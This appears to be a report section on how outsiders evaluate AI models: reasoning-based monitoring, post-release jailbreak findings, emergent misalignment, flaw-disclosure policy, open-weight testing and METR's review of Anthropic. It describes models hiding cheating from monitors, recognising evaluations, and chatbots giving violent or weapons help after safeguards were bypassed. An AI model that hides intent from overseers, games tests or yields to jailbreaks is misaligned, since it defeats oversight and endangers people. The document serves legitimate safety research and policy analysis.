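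Access to a model's raw reasoning has produced one of the larger measured gains, and it does not require access to the weights. In OpenAI research that *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises, a monitoring model caught 95% of another model's cheating on coding tasks when it could read that model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in clinical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more often a model's written reasoning openly used its bias, the more often a black-box auditor identified the bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

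How much an audit gains from a view inside the model depends on how the developer trained it. When OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for reasoning that alerted a monitor, the model eventually learned to cheat without revealing its intent. Apollo Research has requested training records because of the same danger.

Materials from a model's deployment can also make a test more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments. Their measure of how convincingly its tests resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly. An auditor without those materials would have measured about the same amount of cheating, but would have had less reason to believe that the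 figure applied outside the test.

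## What unaffiliated testers have found after release

Unaffiliated testers use only what anyone can buy or download, so they need no invitation, but they usually can't start until a product is released. Since 2025, they have found many kinds of faults, some within days. They do best at checking what customers actually get, because the public product is the right thing to test for that.

### A disputed score and a missing safety report

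In December 2024, OpenAI said that its unreleased o3 model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models scored about 2% at best. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, reported that the public model scored about 10% in its own tests. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) treats the gap as a reason to examine developers' benchmark claims closely.

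Candid.Technology explains that OpenAI's 25% score probably came from a version with more computing power than the one on sale, and that Epoch used an updated set of problems. BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so the company had no false figure to withdraw. But customers couldn't buy the version that scored 25%, and they could learn from Epoch's test what to expect from the one on sale.

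Epoch had financial ties to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see all the problems and solutions except for 50 that Epoch held back. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding became public only when OpenAI announced its record, and that Epoch admitted it should have been more open. This is a conflict of interest, but it can't explain o3's low score, because training on the solutions would have raised it.

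xAI put Grok 4 on sale in July 2025 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe their safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Outsiders therefore had almost no safety claims to check. Over the two days after the release, an anonymous researcher asked the model plainly, without elaborate tricks, for help with chemical weapons, drugs and other dangerous subjects. Grok 4 gave detailed answers, even when the visible summary of its reasoning described the request as dangerous. The researcher concluded on the forum LessWrong that the model had "no meaningful safety guardrails", and Futurism then reported the finding.

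One person's transcripts can't show how often the safeguards failed or what xAI had tested in private. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said xAI had run some tests for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't check this without a published report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The tester reported that xAI had added simple keyword filters within a week of the release, but that these stopped none of the methods the tester had described.

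### Testing what chatbots refuse

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested how ten popular chatbots respond to teenagers who seem to be planning violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the testers opened accounts for 13-year-olds in the US and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses in November and December 2025. They published the results in March 2026. The chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped in every response, and Meta AI in 97%.

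Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. The other nine chatbots averaged about 5%, assuming each gave the same number of responses. This comparison makes it hard for the other companies to argue that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that discourages a teenager from violence. An evaluator contracted to test only one company's model could not have made the comparison. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports similarly large differences in how leading models behave when they work as agents.

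In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran a tougher test in which its staff covertly tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each chatbot produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months.

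GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios and labelled the results A to D, so readers can't tell which result came from which company's product. The test shows that all four sets of safeguards could fail, but it doesn't rank them or measure how much skill an attacker would need. GAO published the findings in November, at least five months after the tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety.

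Larger tests can measure how failure rates depend on the attacker's persistence. Geller's *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim* reports that researchers at Cisco attacked 15 models from five developers. Depending on the model, they succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with a single message, and 8% to 88% of the time when they could adapt over several messages. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 0.73% under attack, in tests that included conversations of several turns. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the prompts and probably the model versions differed, but they illustrate why a customer might want a second measurement from someone who didn't build the safeguards.

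The most disruptive finding came from researchers at Amazon, a company with ties to Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within three days the US government had learned that the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

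Anthropic also found that many weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, the jailbreak was real but gave attackers little they didn't already have, and the government's response was disproportionate. Newswav's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension* reports that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and helps it design standards for judging jailbreaks. The case therefore shows what testers can find by prompting alone, but it doesn't show whether someone without Amazon's connections could have persuaded the government to act.

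### Retraining a closed model through a public service

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives anyone who buys it grey-box access to a model. The customer uploads example conversations, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can query the altered copy. The weights never leave the company's servers.

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly through the company's public service, to write computer code with security holes. The original model rarely did this, but the fine-tuned one did it more than 80% of the time. The team then asked it questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set, while the original gave none, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a press summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for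 example, the fine-tuned model answered that AI should enslave humans.

The team called this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with downloadable weights. The 20% figure applies to questions the researchers selected, so it doesn't estimate how the model would behave in ordinary use. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI sold was not misaligned in this way. The team discovered how such models respond to training, which matters to anyone who retrains one, including the developers. They could not have discovered this by chatting with the finished product.

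*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the result. It also reports that a model can learn to do only the narrow bad task, but that general bad behaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for the training process to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to try to limit the misalignment, but found no strong examples of runs that learned the task equally well with less broad misalignment.

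Zhang and colleagues also compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped substantially with those on the unrelated test questions, which suggests that a shared internal shift is partly responsible for both. Activations recorded before fine-tuning could also help predict how misaligned particular answers would be afterwards. Researchers used public access to discover the effect in a leading commercial model, but they could not explain it that way because a public fine-tuning service returns only text. Comparing activations requires the weights, usually those of an open-weight model.

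### What a customer can't see

Attackers can start using a product on the same day as unaffiliated testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If people can exploit a fault immediately, finding it even three days after release may be too late. The delay does less harm when a fault causes damage slowly, as an inflated benchmark score does.

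Companies can also change a model, its filters or its instructions without telling anyone. In July 2025, shortly before Grok 4 came out, xAI's chatbot began posting offensive replies on X. The programmer Simon Willison looked for the cause in instructions that xAI had published. xAI then blamed a different set of instructions, which it had identified by running experiments on individual lines (Willison, 2025). One of Willison's readers doubted that instructions alone could explain such behaviour. Outsiders had no good way to check, because only xAI could run those experiments on the live system.

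*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a request is refused, the tester often can't tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined it, or the website cut off the answer. If a later tester gets a different result, either the first tester made a mistake or the company changed something. Longpre and colleagues therefore want researchers to have lasting access to fixed versions of models. Outsiders would still need proof of which version the company was serving.

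Customers also usually can't read a model's raw chain of thought, and they can't use models that a company keeps internal or offers only to selected partners. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations. It shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies often run models internally without safeguards. Testing through an API would not reveal this practice.

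### Rules against testing, and a safe harbour

Anyone can test a public product without asking the company, but the standard terms often forbid it. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024, they found that the terms for popular systems prohibited much of the work needed to find serious flaws, including jailbreaking. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

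Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its product could reproduce copyrighted images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but researchers couldn't know in advance whether it would tolerate a particular project.

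Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers two "safe harbours". The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The technical one is a promise not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any that the company suspends by mistake. Without the technical promise, a company could keep the legal one and still end a project by closing a researcher's account.

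Criminals would claim to be researchers to get this protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who misused a flaw would lose it. That works better for lawsuits, which come afterwards, than for blocking accounts, which a company may have to decide on within minutes. They suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace. Researchers would still need permission, but not from the company being evaluated. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this would fail if companies accepted only a few friendly partners. Another option is to let blocked researchers appeal, with public criteria and, ideally, independent review.

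The promises would not protect researchers from criminal prosecution for acts such as generating illegal images. A few months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implicit threat of a ban discourages safety research.

### Where to report a flaw

In 2025, more than 30 researchers, again led by Shayne Longpre, proposed a system for outside testers to report dangerous flaws. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* describes the proposal, and MIT News summarises its three parts: a standard form for reports, support from large companies for outsiders who disclose flaws, and a way to share reports between developers. Sharing matters because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

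In response to an early draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if someone else does. It resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal but binds only the companies that adopt it.

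*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, July 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a tool that turns one submission into a report for every affected developer. A reporter has to fill in only six fields. At launch, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave described what the companies themselves offered in August 2026:

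| Developer and kind of jailbreak | How an outsider can report it | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Paid programme for accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Paid programme for accepted applicants | Only with OpenAI's consent |
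| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No confidentiality agreement, but no place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No confidentiality agreement, but no assurance of a reply |

Barton-Cooper wrote to the SpaceXAI address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful requests. The message included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

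Secrecy is reasonable while a dangerous jailbreak still works, but it is much harder to justify after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after the fix, and tell governments and other affected developers before then. They also object to companies grading the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though a low grade protects the company's reputation. They support a framework Anthropic had recently published for grading cyber jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, and how easily people can find and use them.

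Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open than its channel for weapons. The company opened the cyber channel after the government's intervention over Fable 5, which fits their explanation, but the reason could also be that Anthropic considers publication about weapons more dangerous.

### What testers still have to lose

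Unaffiliated testers aren't wholly independent, because a company can close their ordinary accounts, which they may also need for other projects. An account is usually worth less than the privileged access they could lose in the earlier model of when evaluators stay silent, so the risk of losing it should suppress fewer findings. But Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder topics, or share findings only with close contacts, because they don't know how a company will react.

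A company can't easily silence everyone with an account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 people can each test a product, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular fault and publishing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 79%. If a ban scares off half of them, that chance falls to about 54%. A single ban could plausibly have such an effect, because many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something.

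Free or subsidised research credits tie testers more closely to the company. Someone who can't afford thousands of queries may depend on a company's access programme, and the company decides whom to admit. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped with getting access. They also warn that companies may favour people who share their values. Their sample was informal and included only people who had stayed in the field, so it can't establish how common favouritism is.

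Hoping for a job at a developer could influence testers in a similar way, as Alfour argued about evaluators who work with the companies. There is little direct evidence of this, and the same hope can also lead testers to look harder for flaws, because finding an impressive one is a good way to get a company's attention. GAO depended less on the companies than most testers do. It is publicly funded, and it found ways to continue when platforms suspended accounts during its tests.

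Many other testers have mixed roles. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release for many developers and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave reports that companies dispute how serious FAR.AI's findings are, decide alone when to fix the problems, and don't guarantee that they will act.

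## Open-weight models as test subjects that need no permission

An outsider with an API account can see only what a closed model writes. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the same outsider can read and overwrite its activations, compute gradients, fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests, and publish the results without asking anyone. The developer can't withdraw or change a copy that someone has already downloaded, so another team can repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model.

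Open weights seem to remove the conflict between depth and independence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats open release as a form of oversight because regulators, civil society and researchers can all look for flaws and check the developer's claims. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see a closed model's activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of it, but this risk doesn't arise when the weights are already public. The developer still has the important power to decide whether to publish the weights.

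### The leading open models and how far they trail

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares them with closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind public closed models.

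The gap varies a lot between tasks, as the scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo illustrate:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
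| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic, US | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | OpenAI, US | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself and drew the private tasks from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo. Even so, the two best open models beat both closed ones at coding, but fell far behind them on scientific work.

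Other measures put the delay at four to eight months. Epoch AI (2026) found an average of four months on its general index since January. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All these figures compare open models only with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models probably trail the leading companies' internal systems by more.

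### What evaluators did with the weights

In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the weights on cloud servers under its own control and tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and cyberattacks. Two of the benchmarks used questions that were not public. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

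By DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer in performance to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private software benchmark, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and public questions can end up in training data, so rankings based on public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

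If CAISI had sent the same questions through DeepSeek's API, DeepSeek would have received the private ones, and CAISI could not have been sure which version of the model answered or whether a filter had intervened.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach and also covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. CAISI tested the model with its refusal training in place and calls the results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI could have removed them itself without permission, but it chose not to test the model without them, which is its most worrying version.

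The comparison still depended on access that ordinary customers don't have. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off.

A developer can also delay outside work by releasing a model's weights after launching the product. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it between those dates. They ran only a selection of tests because of the hosting arrangements, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of the model's overall cyber capability therefore rested on one benchmark with 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.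 It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Two weeks after the planned release of the weights, Anzen Research, a small independent group, published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). The audit compared Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with the official weights running unfiltered on another company's servers. An outsider can't make this comparison for a closed model unless the developer provides an unfiltered version. However, Agarwal had the model's reasoning switched on in Moonshot's service and off on the other company's servers, so either the filter or the reasoning setting could have caused a difference in behaviour.

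These evaluations sent the models text and read their replies, but did not examine their activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the activations of six smaller open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, to find out whether models register the difference between a test and real use, and whether they mention it. They used 16 pairs of prompts in which one version told the model it was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two versions gave them a direction, and they measured where the activations for new prompts fell along it.

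In every model, at least one layer separated real chat messages from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Choosing the best layer probably overstates how well the method works, and chat messages differ from benchmark questions in style as well as purpose. A grading model found no sign that the models wrote about being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test. On one of the two measures of agreement, a random direction did at least as well for four of the six models.

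But the direction affected what the models wrote. When the team pushed activations towards the test side, the average score for mentioning a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model. With only an API, the team could have graded the answers but could not have measured or changed the activations.

### Judging the model itself and developing methods

Tests of an open-weight model are most reliable as evidence about that model, and many people use these models. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. In August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

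Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Such results apply to the weights as published. A business that fine-tunes the model or adds filters has a different product, which needs its own tests.

Open models are also good for developing methods, because researchers can try a technique, share the exact model, and let others look for mistakes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that censor some subjects. This censorship comes from the developers, unlike the planted faults in most auditing games, and researchers can check the models' answers against public facts.

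For other questions, researchers still need to train a specific behavior into a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a known marker that responds strongly to signs of evaluation. Researchers can use the marker to measure how well a technique changes whether the model treats its situation as an evaluation. Telling the model plainly that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero, and worked better than adding a direction to its activations. Evaluators could try this simpler method first on a closed model, though a model that discounts its instructions might not respond in the same way.

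Researchers can do this kind of work even on very large models. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) compared activations throughout Kimi 2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, to study how it approaches scientific problems.

### Carrying a finding over to a closed model

Drawing conclusions about a closed model from an open one is much riskier. The two usually differ in training data, size and safety training, and the developer of a closed model controls more of what surrounds it. Developers of closed models often combine safety training with content classifiers and enforcement of their usage rules. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that none of these measures protects reliably once people can run and alter a model themselves.

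Even models from the same developer can differ widely in safety. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an agent. Direct attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time and indirect ones 32.8%. The model was substantially less safe than every closed model tested in the same framework, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.2. Anyone who used it as a stand-in for GPT-5.2 would have badly underestimated the closed model's safety.

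One argument that findings about open models apply to closed ones is that some open models may have learned from closed ones. The congressional report says that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A model trained on another's answers might pick up some of its behaviour and so be a better stand-in for it. But it would learn from the text, so it might produce the same answers through different internal processes.

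Some detection tools transfer between open models. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained probes to recognise attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, then applied them to other models without retraining. The models came from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and had 4 to 109 billion parameters. The probes worked well between several models of the same family, and many kept substantial predictive power across families.

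*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe can also transfer across model families. Activations from different models aren't directly comparable, because the models have different internal dimensions. The researchers therefore gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and described each activation by how similar it was to the model's activations on those prompts. This puts the activations in a common format, but a tester still needs the new model's activations, and the probes in *The Model's Tell* need its log-probabilities. An outsider using these tools on a closed model therefore depends on what its developer provides.

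*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) suggests a way to monitor closed models without access to their activations. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, rereads another model's transcripts, and a probe uses the small model's activations to detect whether the other model came across malicious instructions in material it was reading. The method suits this purpose because those instructions are in the transcript. If a closed model suspects a test and never writes that down, the transcript may contain no trace of the suspicion.

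Attacks are easier to carry over from open models to closed ones because anyone can check with a few queries whether they still work. Some prompts computed on open models did work on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Nobody can use queries alone to check for signs of test awareness that a closed model doesn't put in writing. Heidari and colleagues found that internal signs of test awareness often don't match what open models write, and Anthropic found the same in Mythos Preview. These findings are a good reason to look for the mismatch in the next closed model, but they don't show how often it will occur there or whether it will affect the model's behaviour.

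Testers can also find more faults in a model when they can inspect its internals, so a longer list of known faults doesn't mean that the model is worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the access conditions separately from the behaviour that testers measured.

### What the download leaves out

Published weights reveal little about how training produced them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most releases also lack intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders also can't see how Moonshot or Amazon uses its models internally, or what its monitors have caught. To learn these things, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation as much for an open model as for a closed one.

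Hardware is a more ordinary obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home. Nvidia's H200, one of the processors CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a tester would need about 40 of them just to hold the full weights, or about 10 for the compressed version. Fine-tuning all the weights usually takes several times more memory.

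Testers can pay a hosting company to run the model, but most such services return only text, which leaves testers with only black-box or grey-box access. Compression can change how a model behaves, so testers have to check that their copy performs like the original. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

A few developers release nearly everything. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. The American nonprofit Ai2 publishes the same materials for its Olmo models, along with checkpoints, which allowed Heidari and colleagues to compare four stages of training in Olmo 3. The base model already represented some difference between tests and real use. The first round of fine-tuning on example answers strengthened this signal, and its direction barely changed after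 that. In the larger Olmo 3 model, the share of answers with any sign of test awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

Fully open models are much less capable than the systems that worry Apollo Research, which wants to make this kind of comparison inside the leading companies. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and fits on one large graphics processor. Mozilla found that the best models that run on one processor scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, while the best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the leading closed model. Olmo 3 may be too weak to scheme in the way Apollo describes, so a checkpoint test that works on it would still need a trial on a frontier training run.

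## What embedded evaluators were allowed to see and publish in 2026

Even developers that publish their models' weights usually keep their training records and monitoring logs private, and evaluators must accept the developer's conditions to see them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to open some of these records to outsiders. The agreements gave evaluators much more access than any customer gets, but restricted what they could publish.

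### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR used its access at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for people to manage the risks. Outsiders can hardly measure the speedup, because the newest models and the records of how staff use them are internal.

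Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included the computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

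METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main published measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

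Other ways of doing the analysis gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for about 0.2.

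Including scores for recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers could not have known how close to two the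 estimate was until METR told them.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping its competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is particularly unfortunate because the doubled rate of progress applies only to the past year, and future progress depends partly on whether something, such as a shortage of computing power, slows the research. Mowshowitz says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't check how it reached that view.

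METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The table shows readers which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but they can't judge how strong that evidence is.

The published part was still enough for someone to challenge Anthropic's account. Anthropic had just written in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and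 saw only the public version.

Cotra may be right, but the estimate is 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate may or may not have passed two. The redacted evidence might have narrowed that range or shown that experts could reasonably disagree about it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

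Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. This is a fair objection to Anthropic's stated reason, since members of parliament don't build competing models. Every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, but Anthropic had already accepted that risk with METR.

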